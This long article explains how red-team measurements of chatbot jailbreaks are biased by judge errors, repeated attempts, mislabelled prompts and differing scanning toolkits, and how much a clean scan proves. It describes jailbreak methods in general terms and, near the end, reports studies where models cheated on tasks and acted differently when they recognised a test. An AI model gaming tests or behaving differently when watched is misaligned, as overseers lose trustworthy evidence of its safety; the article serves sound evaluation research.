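This gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable because the reported rate and the judge's false positive rate are both 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. With the same judge and number of labels but a reported rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

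The error rates must also come from the system under test. If the buyer used system A's error rates to correct system B's result, the answer would be (0.46 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 27% instead of 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that sharing error rates between models could lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. On biology exam questions, two judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. The study judged exam answers rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same.

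*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed. Precision also falls as the target model gets safer. The judge in the careers example has a precision of 90% when half of all attacks succeed, but only 16% when 2% do, so a precision figure from someone else's benchmark could be badly wrong for a well-defended chatbot.

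### One attempt or hundreds

Researchers also differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *K* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack works once in a hundred tries on average (*p* = 0.01), the probability that it works at least once in *K* = 392 independent tries is 0.98. Its ASR is therefore 1% if each try is scored separately, but 98% if a single success in 392 tries is enough.

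Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaks. Generation Exploitation collected eight answers per goal under each of 49 settings and used the most promising one. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a computer-generated string to the prompt, got one answer per goal, and its ASR was 31%. The original paper concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, but the test gave that method 392 chances for every one that its rival had. Promptfoo warns its users about the same problem in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*.

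To isolate the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). But the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature.

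This happened because higher temperatures spread the chance of success over more prompts. Suppose one prompt always fails and another succeeds 40% of the time, for an average of 20%. After 49 tries, only the second prompt is likely to have succeeded. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 tries. The pattern was less clear for the smaller version of the model, whose single-answer rate also rose.

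The researchers then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified prompts from a large study of jailbreaks to the smaller Llama 2 Chat model. The original study had reported a 31% success rate with one answer per prompt. The rate was 83% when any of 50 answers could count. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%, even though they also had about 50 attempts.

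The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different judges. The re-run also used a temperature of 2.0, which is higher than a company would normally choose for a chatbot. Still, it is strong evidence that anyone presenting a new multi-attempt jailbreak should first compare it with asking the same question repeatedly.

The right counting rule depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep opening new conversations with the careers chatbot needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success across all attempts. For an applicant who asks once, the failure rate per answer is more useful. Garak reports both kinds of result without making the difference obvious. If each of 840 answers had a 1% chance of failure, the failure rate would be about 1%, but Garak would almost certainly print FAIL, because it does so after even one bad answer.

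Jailbreak templates involve a similar choice. Suppose a company tries three templates, and each succeeds on a different third of its goals. The ASR is 33% if the company reports the best single template, but 100% if it counts a goal as a success when any template works.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then after 392 attempts it will probably have flagged at least one answer for 98% of goals, even if the chatbot never fails. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each goal. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. In a small scan, a person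 could read the flagged answers.

### Prompts that break no rule

If a test's prompts don't ask for anything harmful, its attack success rate is misleading even when the judge makes no mistakes. The 160 prompts in the re-run came from 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. In some categories, such as adult content, unmodified prompts had success rates of 80% or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many did not ask for anything the policies prohibited. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

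They examined the ten prompts about political activities most closely, comparing them with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could do a task, such as writing campaign emails for different groups, without giving the details it would need. A model could therefore count as jailbroken for replying "Yes, which groups?"

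The detailed review covers only one category, political activities, so it does not show what share of all 160 prompts had this problem. But it casts doubt on the original study's claim that jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category despite OpenAI's ban. These prompts may have been easier to answer than those for crime. Deployers can check for this problem by reading each prompt and asking whether a helpful answer would break one of their own rules.

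### How often judges agree with people

Gao compared four judges with the majority vote of three human raters on 596 answers from HarmBench. The raters labeled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall (the true positive rate).

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 90% | 53% |
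| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 57% | 3% |

The classifier raised too many false alarms, while the three language models missed many harmful answers. But the language models were small, and Gao did not adjust their instructions to improve the results, so the table is weak evidence of how well a leading model would judge. The classifier also had an advantage because the answers came from the set its developers had used to validate it.

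Gao also found that adding harmless-sounding text around an unchanged harmful answer could change the language models' verdicts. The classifier was mostly unaffected, though an attacker with access to its weights could still fool it.

Schwinn and colleagues found that the same classifier performed much worse. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under several attacks, then tested four specialized safety judges on a balanced subset of 2,746. The judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

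The choice of answers explains at least part of the gap between these figures and Gao's 90%. Human raters saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading thousands of obvious refusals but also removed most of the easy cases. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes judges' accuracy on suspicious answers, and their accuracy over a whole scan would probably be higher. The result still matters because suspicious answers determine the ASR.

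Smaller checks in recent jailbreaking papers give mixed results. In *RedDarwin*, the judge agreed with one human rater on 95 of 100 answers and with another on 96. Its labels gave an ASR of 47%, compared with 42% and 45% for the humans. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly released judges gave ASRs about 30% apart for the same two models. *RedDarwin* shows that a judge can work well on a particular task, but it would be risky to expect the same from a different judge or attack.

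Using several judges helps less than hoped because they tend to make the same mistakes. When every other judge in the Schwinn study was wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

Raters also need a definition of harm before they can label anything. Schwinn and colleagues told raters to count instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would not work. A company worried about practical help for criminals might reasonably exclude instructions that would not work, and the same judge would then have different error rates.

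### Finding a failure without measuring a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable without producing a rate. If the careers chatbot reveals one real applicant's address, the company has found a fault it needs to fix, whether the attack took one attempt or 392. A person can check the judge's verdict by comparing the address with the company's records. The researchers' criticism applies when someone uses an ASR to claim that one system is safer than another, or that an update has made a system safer.

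### What a tool needs to log

A company that has only the final percentage cannot correct it later. To apply another judge or counting rule, it needs every answer, including those the first judge passed, along with the goal, the full conversation and the order of the attempts. It should also keep the target model's version, instructions and temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments partly because existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

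A report should describe the judge just as exactly. PyRIT treats a judge as new if its type, instructions, model or settings change. Two judges that Microsoft lists both use GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.9, but one is 81% accurate and the other 74%, presumably because their instructions differ. A report that names only the model would not distinguish them. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the log should include the original scores so that others can apply a different cutoff.

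Missing answers need their own label. The British government's AI Security Institute says the text-matching scorers in Inspect, its evaluation framework, mark an empty answer as incorrect but also log the reason. Without that reason, an analyst might mistake a broken connection for a successful defence. Inspect can also save answers without scoring them and apply a judge later, which makes it easier to try several judges on the same run.

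Some results cannot be recalculated even from a complete log. A multi-turn attack in PyRIT ends as soon as the judge scores it as a success. If a better judge later scores it as a failure, the log cannot show whether the next message would have worked, so the company has to run the attack again.

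## What happened when four toolkits tested the same models

When a company scans its chatbot with a second toolkit, the attacks, the judge and the counting rules all change at the same time. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the results can differ by running garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against the same four language models: Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper first appeared in 2024 and was presented in 2025 at a workshop of ICSE, a software engineering conference.

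The toolkits date from around September 2024, so the scores don't show what the current versions would find. The researchers picked these four from a survey of 16 scanners because they seemed the most complete and best maintained. Promptfoo was among the 12 they left out. The four toolkits sent about 5,500 prompts in total, nearly three-quarters of them from garak, and each toolkit's own judge scored the answers. The researchers then labelled 1,045 attacks and answers by hand to check the judges.

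### The conflicting scores

All four toolkits tried to jailbreak the models. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) they reported.

| Toolkit | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

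The choice of toolkit affected the rate more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the four models, the rate ranged from 14% with PyRIT to 57% with garak, while the average over the four toolkits ranged only from 25% for Llama 3 8B to 47% for Command R. Depending on the toolkit, Llama 3 8B could look fairly safe, at 7%, or alarming, at 45%.

The toolkits also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who ignored the percentages couldn't rely on the ranking alone either. Command R was the weakest model under garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval, but the second strongest under PyRIT. That second place means little on its own, because one percentage point in PyRIT's test is about three prompts. The reversal between Command R and Mistral Small is more convincing. Attacks on Command R succeeded about three times as often as on Mistral Small with Giskard, but about a quarter as often with PyRIT.

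The choice of model also seemed to matter more with some toolkits than with others. Command R appeared nearly six times as vulnerable as Llama in Giskard's results. In CyberSecEval's results, the two models were six points apart, a gap that could be due to chance with 251 prompts.

In two other categories, only two of the toolkits had comparable attacks.

| Category and toolkit | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
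|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, garak | 252 | 74.3% | 45.8% | 82.4% | 65% |
| Code generation, CyberSecEval | 757 | 10% | 13.5% | 13.75% | 19.5% |
| Context and continuation, garak | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% |
| Context and continuation, Giskard | 100 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 26% |

GPT-4o was the worst of the four models at code generation according to CyberSecEval, but the second best according to garak. In the "context and continuation" category, Mistral Small had the highest rate in garak's tests and the lowest in Giskard's.

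### Different tests under one name

Much of the disagreement over code probably arises because the category is so broad. To compare the toolkits, the researchers sorted about 35 kinds of attack into five groups. In the code group, garak asks the model to write malware. CyberSecEval also tests malicious requests, but many of its prompts check for careless programming. One test gives the model the ten lines that came before a known security flaw in a real program and checks whether the model writes the flaw again. Another gives the model an ordinary instruction based on the same flaw. A model could write malware on request and still avoid most of these flaws, so 82.4% and 13.75% could both be correct for Mistral Small.

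These tests also assume different kinds of users. Someone who requests malware wants to do harm, but an honest programmer can ask for ordinary code and get a flawed program. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar example in *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*. A tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential files does not show whether the assistant might destroy important systems while working for a well-meaning user.

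The tests in the context and continuation group have even less in common. Garak's include misleading claims that the model should reject, while Giskard's check for stereotypes, flattery of the user's opinions, leaks of personal data and even answers in the wrong format. There is no reason to expect such different tests to produce the same ranking of models.

The term "jailbreak" also covers several kinds of test. The garak prompts included role-play jailbreaks, encoded requests and questions from Do Not Answer, a set of harmful questions asked directly. One of Giskard's tests added control characters, such as a backspace, to a prompt and checked for a large change in the answer. Such a change can show that a model is unstable without showing that it broke a safety rule.

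Giskard and PyRIT also lacked ready-made versions of some attacks, so the researchers built those themselves by following the toolkits' instructions. PyRIT's low rates may therefore partly reflect how they built these attacks, and a more experienced operator might have got higher rates.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Differences between the judges alone could produce a gap as large as the one for Llama. Suppose both toolkits sent attacks that actually succeeded 20% of the time. A judge that caught every success but also flagged 24% of the failed attacks would report 39%, which was garak's figure. A judge that caught only 35% of the successes and flagged no failed attacks would report 7%, which was PyRIT's.

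These two imaginary judges would be wrong about 19% and 13% of all answers. For Llama's jailbreak results, the paper gives smaller margins of error, 10.7% for garak and 0.03% for PyRIT. If those margins are right, the prompts or the counting must account for some of the gap. But there are good reasons to doubt them, as explained below.

The toolkits also count attempts differently. Garak scores each answer separately, so collecting more answers makes the attack success rate more precise but doesn't raise it on average. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), for example, collected three answers per prompt. In PyRIT's multi-turn attack, a higher turn limit gives the attacker more chances to succeed, which can raise the rate.

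Models can also rank differently under single prompts than under longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, found this when it tested leading closed models with both. PyRIT's 2024 results show a similar effect. Its single-turn jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4o 9% of the time, while its multi-turn attacks succeeded 45% of the time, the highest multi-turn rate of the four models.

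Brokman's team could not tell these causes apart because each toolkit used its own prompts, judge and way of counting. A better experiment would change one of these at a time. For example, the researchers could have passed garak's saved answers to PyRIT's judge and PyRIT's to garak's. If the rates had then moved close together, the judges would have been the main cause; otherwise, the prompts would have been the next thing to examine. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) takes this approach to counting by studying how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions within a single benchmark.

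The paper concludes from garak's high success rates that garak has the best attack prompts. This is hard to accept because garak's own judge produced the rates, and a judge that raises many false alarms makes any attack look good.

### What the judges got wrong

The hand labels showed errors in all four toolkits. The worst case was garak's context and continuation test on Command R, where the margin of error was 26.4%, larger than the reported attack success rate of 23%. Brokman and colleagues equate this margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

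Some small scoring mistakes made models look safer than they were. For example, one garak jailbreak told the model to answer as a character called "ANTI-DAN". The model did so but left out the colon that the judge required after the name, so the judge marked the answer as safe.

Giskard produced the opposite error. It sent a model a request for help hacking a school's computer system, and the model refused. Another language model had written the requirements for a good answer, including that the assistant offer users a way to report problems. The refusal did not mention one, so the judge counted it as a failure. The company had described the assistant as working without any outside mechanisms, which should have ruled out that requirement.

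PyRIT's judge could also misread its instructions. One attack called for two replies to the same question, a normal one and a jailbroken one. The model refused in the first and gave the forbidden advice in the second. The judge identified the advice but rated the whole answer safe because it included a refusal.

The researchers found the language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard more reliable than the fixed rules in garak and CyberSecEval. The direction of this result is plausible, but the hand-labelled sample was probably too easy because the researchers left out any answer that wasn't clearly a success or a failure. Schwinn and colleagues had the opposite problem because they kept mostly suspicious answers. The error rate over a whole scan probably lies between the rates for these two samples.

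The sample was also narrow. All 120 labelled garak jailbreaks came from one collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts, although garak's 802 jailbreak prompts included several other types. For code generation, some of the labelled garak prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences meant to provoke toxic language, so a judge's accuracy on them is weak evidence that it can recognize malware.

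### Margins that look too small

Several of the published margins are implausibly small. PyRIT's jailbreaks have margins of 0.01% for Command R and 0.03% for Llama. Garak's attacks with computer-generated strings have margins of 0.05% to 0.2%, although there were only 41 prompts.

PyRIT's multi-turn test reported a 31% success rate for Command R from 20 prompts, with a margin of 0.1%. A margin for sampling error would have to be much larger, usually about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence for such a small sample. If the margin is instead the share of labelled answers that the judge got wrong, one mistake in 41 answers would already make it 2.4%, and even one mistake in all 1,045 labelled answers would make it about 0.1%.

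A unit error might explain this. If someone entered 0.2 as a fraction and the table added a percent sign, the real figure would be 20%, close to many of the other entries. This is a guess, but if it is right, one of the paper's conclusions would change. PyRIT's average margin for multi-turn attacks would rise from 10% to about 17%, slightly above garak's 15% for jailbreaks. PyRIT would keep most of its advantage for single-turn jailbreaks, with an average of about 7%.

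The reported multi-turn rates of 31%, 9%, 19% and 45% are inconsistent with one result for each of 20 prompts, which would make every rate a multiple of 5%. The researchers may have repeated some conversations, but then the number of attempts was not 20, and readers need the real number to judge how precise the rates are.

A later paper by Erez and colleagues, co-written by Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein, who both worked on the four-toolkit study, gives more reason for doubt. It tested the default judges in a newer version of garak, which were right about only 66% of answers to "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks and 21% of answers to malware requests. The earlier margins for garak's code tests were between 14.5% and 18.3%. The two studies used different models and checked the judges in different ways, but it is hard to see how both could describe the same malware judge.

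The main finding holds even if every margin is unreliable. Four toolkits reported very different rates for the same models, and a company would have seen those rates in its reports. The doubts affect the explanation for the differences, particularly any claim about which toolkit has the best judge.

### What has changed since 2024

No comparable test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so nobody has shown whether the current versions agree any better. The closest follow-up, by Erez and colleagues, covers only garak. They kept the attacks and answers fixed and found that the choice of judge can move a category's ASR by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. That is about the size of the gap between garak and PyRIT on Llama.

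Other recent comparisons mostly list features. Wang and colleagues counted attack methods, and Dheekonda and colleagues described how each toolkit works. In *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, Giskard's founders, John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), compared nine products and put their own first. They also warned that one can learn "almost nothing" from a feature list about whether a tool will find the weaknesses that matter in a particular application, which is a good reason not to rely on their own comparison.

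The toolkits have changed a great deal. In 2024, Giskard had eight kinds of test, and its prompt-injection test used a fixed set of 35 prompts. Giskard now advertises more than 50 kinds of probe, with attacks that adapt over several turns and checks on what an agent does with its tools. Dheekonda and colleagues report that PyRIT can work with images, audio and video. A new test with the default settings might miss some of the toolkits' improvements, including garak's multi-turn attacks.

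New features do not guarantee better scoring. *Agentic Security* (2026) cites a complaint on the project's public issue list that PyRIT's judges counted errors and blocked replies as failed attacks, which made jailbreaks look rarer than they were. It also cites a proposed change to how one judge handles replies that a filter has partly blocked. If the 2024 version had the same fault, it could have contributed to PyRIT's low rates, because the models in the four-toolkit test ran through Microsoft's Azure service, where content filters can block a reply before the judge sees all of it.

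### Running several toolkits together

A cautious company might respond to these conflicts by running all four toolkits. This used to be awkward because the toolkits often need incompatible versions of other software. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes a free package from the data company Databricks that makes it easier. BlackIce bundles 14 tools, including promptfoo and all four from the 2024 test, in a single container (a ready-to-run software environment). Most of the tools are installed separately inside it so that they do not interfere with each other.

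BlackIce fixes the version of each tool, so two teams with the same container can repeat each other's tests more easily. But a team that never updates the container will keep running old attacks. Users can also modify the tools. For example, Kaplan and colleagues suggest changing CyberSecEval so that the target model receives a company's own safety instructions.

Using several toolkits should reveal more faults than using one. A company that used only PyRIT in 2024 might have thought Command R was fairly resistant to jailbreaks, but the other three toolkits' reports would have shown otherwise. The toolkits don't need to agree to be useful in this way, because the company can read the answers that any of them flagged and fix the real failures.

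But reading those answers takes time. If a chatbot resisted all 5,500 prompts from the 2024 test and the judges wrongly flagged 10% of its answers, people would have about 550 false alarms to check. Checking only flagged answers would also miss any successful attacks that the judges failed to flag, and any risks that none of the toolkits tested.

Combining the rates would be a mistake. Llama's four jailbreak scores average 25%, but that number does not describe any real attacker or defined set of attacks. Adding a fifth toolkit could change the average sharply even if the model stayed the same. A majority vote does not help much either when the toolkits test different things.

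Kaplan and colleagues map the tools to two lists of AI security risks, one of them Databricks' own, and conclude that the coverage is comprehensive. They do not compare the tools' results or provide a common scoring rule. The mapping shows that at least one tool has a test for a risk, but not how often the test works. Because the package includes PyRIT and a separate library of judges, a skilled user could save every tool's answers and give them all to one judge. This would remove differences between judges as a cause of disagreement, so any remaining gap would come from the attacks, the counting or that judge's uneven errors.

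### Making judges qualify

Brokman and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, in which a toolkit would qualify to test for a risk only if its judge is accurate enough on that risk, no matter how many relevant attacks the toolkit has. They want regulators to set the minimum standards. They also suggest a shared platform where developers could upload their scanners and compare them on tests that change as new attacks appear.

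Erez and colleagues' results show what such a rule might do. They compared the default judges and several language models with a reference judge in 22 of garak's attack categories.

| Required accuracy | Categories where garak's default judge qualifies | Categories where Grok 4.1 qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| 90% | 4 of 22 | 15 of 22 |

With an 80% requirement, garak could not have reported results for malware requests, misleading claims or "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks without a different judge. That would have been a useful warning to anyone relying on those results. Garak could also have used the best judge for each category. Its own string-matching judge would meet the requirement for recitation of published writing, where Grok falls just short, and Microsoft's Phi-4 would meet it for the TAP attacks, where Grok also fails.

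No judge that Erez and colleagues tried reached 80% for encoded requests, controversial topics or attempts to leak data through web content. On controversial topics, the best judge scored 62.5%. They suggest that when every judge does badly, the definition of success may be unclear, so developers should rewrite the test or remove it. That seems better than looking for a more capable judge, since people might also interpret the definition differently.

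One weakness of the proposal is that it measures judges by accuracy. If only 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that calls every answer safe is 98% accurate but detects none of the successful attacks. A qualifying rule should set separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms. The test answers also need to resemble those of the system the deployer will scan, because a judge's errors can vary between models and attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues warned. A judge certified on GPT-4o's answers might not be reliable for a small model that replies in Polish.

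Even with a perfect judge, toolkits would still differ in their attack libraries. A toolkit could qualify in the privacy category with a single old prompt that every new model resists. The rule would also need a requirement for the attacks, which is harder to write because no one has a complete list of the attacks a system may face.

The developers of garak and PyRIT already publish accuracy figures for their judges, so a deployer could apply its own minimum accuracy without waiting for a regulator. Its report should still include the categories where a judge falls below that minimum but mark them as unreliable, because a reader might otherwise assume that the system had no problem there.

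## How much a passed test proves

Suppose the careers chatbot resists every attack in a scan and the judge makes no mistakes. The chatbot might still fail occasionally. If it fails on a share p of attacks like these, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the probability that it survives n independent attacks:

(1 − p)^n

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass all 50 attacks in a test 61% of the time, so a clean result from 50 attacks is weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The company would need 299 attacks before such a chatbot had less than a 5% chance of passing.

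The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 520 passed tests with no failures, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If people made a thousand such attacks on the chatbot in a year, it could still fail about six times.

A chatbot this bad would have a 5% chance of passing. If a chatbot has passed, the chance that it is this bad also depends on how likely the company thought that was before the scan.

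### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence by comparing two possibilities. Either the system has an unacceptable failure rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which in most of the examples is half of p. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the chance that the worse system passes divided by the chance that the better one does:

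likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

To get its new odds that the system is the worse one, the company multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| | Unacceptable rate of 1% | Unacceptable rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worse system passes | 0.5% | 59.4% |
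| Chance that the better system passes | 7.4% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Odds shift towards the better system | 13.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Evidence in bits (one bit doubles the odds) | 3.78 | 0.375 |
| Chance of the worse system, if it was 50% before | 6.8% | 43.5% |

The same clean report is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%. Insisting on a clean report also has a drawback, because the first column shows that even the better system, which fails 0.5% of the time, would fail at least once in about 93% of scans this size.

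Comparing p with half of p is a choice, and it affects the result at 1% more than the result at 0.1%. If the alternative were a chatbot that never failed, 520 clean tests would still be weak evidence against a 0.1% failure rate, shifting the odds by a factor of only 1.7. For a 1% failure rate, the factor would rise from 13.7 to about 186.

### How many tests are enough

A company can decide in advance how far it wants a clean result to shift the odds. If τ is the likelihood ratio it wants, such as 0.1 for a tenfold shift, the number of tests it needs is:

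n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)], or roughly 2 × ln(1/τ) ÷ p

Kaur calculated these sample sizes:

| Unacceptable rate | Worse system passes less than 5% of the time | Odds shift 2 times | Odds shift 10 times | Odds shift 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

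How strong the evidence from a passed test needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a company starts with even odds that its chatbot is safe, and thinks launching an unsafe one would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should require a test result that shifts the odds toward safety 100-fold.

If a deployer can run at most N tests, the same formula gives the lowest failure rate for which a clean result can meet the standard, roughly 2 × ln(1/τ) ÷ N. With 100,000 tests and a standard of only doubling the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, a clean result cannot meet even that standard. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, and a generous one for most deployers. The packaged version of garak described earlier sends about 29,000 requests by default, spread over many different risks.

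For such rare harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets. The careers company could easily remove the chatbot's access to other applicants' files. It could then check the permissions directly and would no longer need thousands of attacks to estimate how often the chatbot leaks those files.

Showing that an update has made a chatbot safer takes more test prompts than ruling out a high failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the company would need about 3,679 prompts for each version. With 520 prompts for each, the chance would be 23%.

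The paper finds that, at a rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour a lower failure rate. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate and favours the lower one. The paper explains this, but its abstract describes the clean result as "outweighing" a reproduced failure. That is easy to misread as meaning that a clean report can make up for a known leak, which the company would still have to fix.

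### What the calculation assumes

Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company with a commercial interest in how others test their systems. The derivations still need little trust, because anyone can check them by hand and Kaur acknowledges that the underlying bound comes from a 1983 medical statistics article. It is harder to tell whether a real scan meets the assumptions.

One assumption is that the scoring rule stays fixed, because p is the failure rate as measured by a particular judge. If a judge missed half of the failures, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests.

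The calculation also assumes that the test prompts represent what the chatbot will face. A company could run a million clean tests in English and learn little about attacks in Polish. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the real queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to contain attacks. A comparison with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

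Tests may also be unrepresentative because models that recognize a test may behave differently in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and newer models from the same company did better. It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. In a small experiment that peralice (2026) calls tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI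 did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A passed test could therefore overstate or understate a system's safety, and running more of the same tests would not show which.

### Variants of one prompt

The assumption that toolkits most often violate is that test results are independent of each other. Suppose the company asks the chatbot for an applicant's address 300 times and changes only the applicant's name. If the chatbot refuses the first request, it will probably refuse the other 299 for the same reason. The company has then learned very little beyond how the chatbot handles that one kind of request.

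The garak result of 840/840 described earlier has this problem because it comes from 168 prompts with five answers each. If the five answers to each prompt were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.36%. If the chatbot always treated the same prompt the same way, the company would effectively have only 168 tests, and the limit would be 1.8%. The actual limit is probably between these two figures.

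Statisticians use the design effect to estimate how much such clusters reduce a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. Suppose a set of 520 prompts consists of clusters of ten variants, with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274, which no longer meets the 299-test standard.

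Conversations with adaptive attackers yield even fewer trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

Reports often leave out the information needed to make these corrections. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. It had collected five answers per prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not the share of all answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

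### A tool that breaks every model

Even a powerful attack cannot separate safer systems from less safe ones if it works equally well on all of them. Suppose an automated attack succeeds in 90% of runs against both unsafe chatbots and fairly safe ones. It fails in 10% of runs against both, so a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help to classify the chatbot. A successful attack doesn't help either, although it does reveal a fault to fix.

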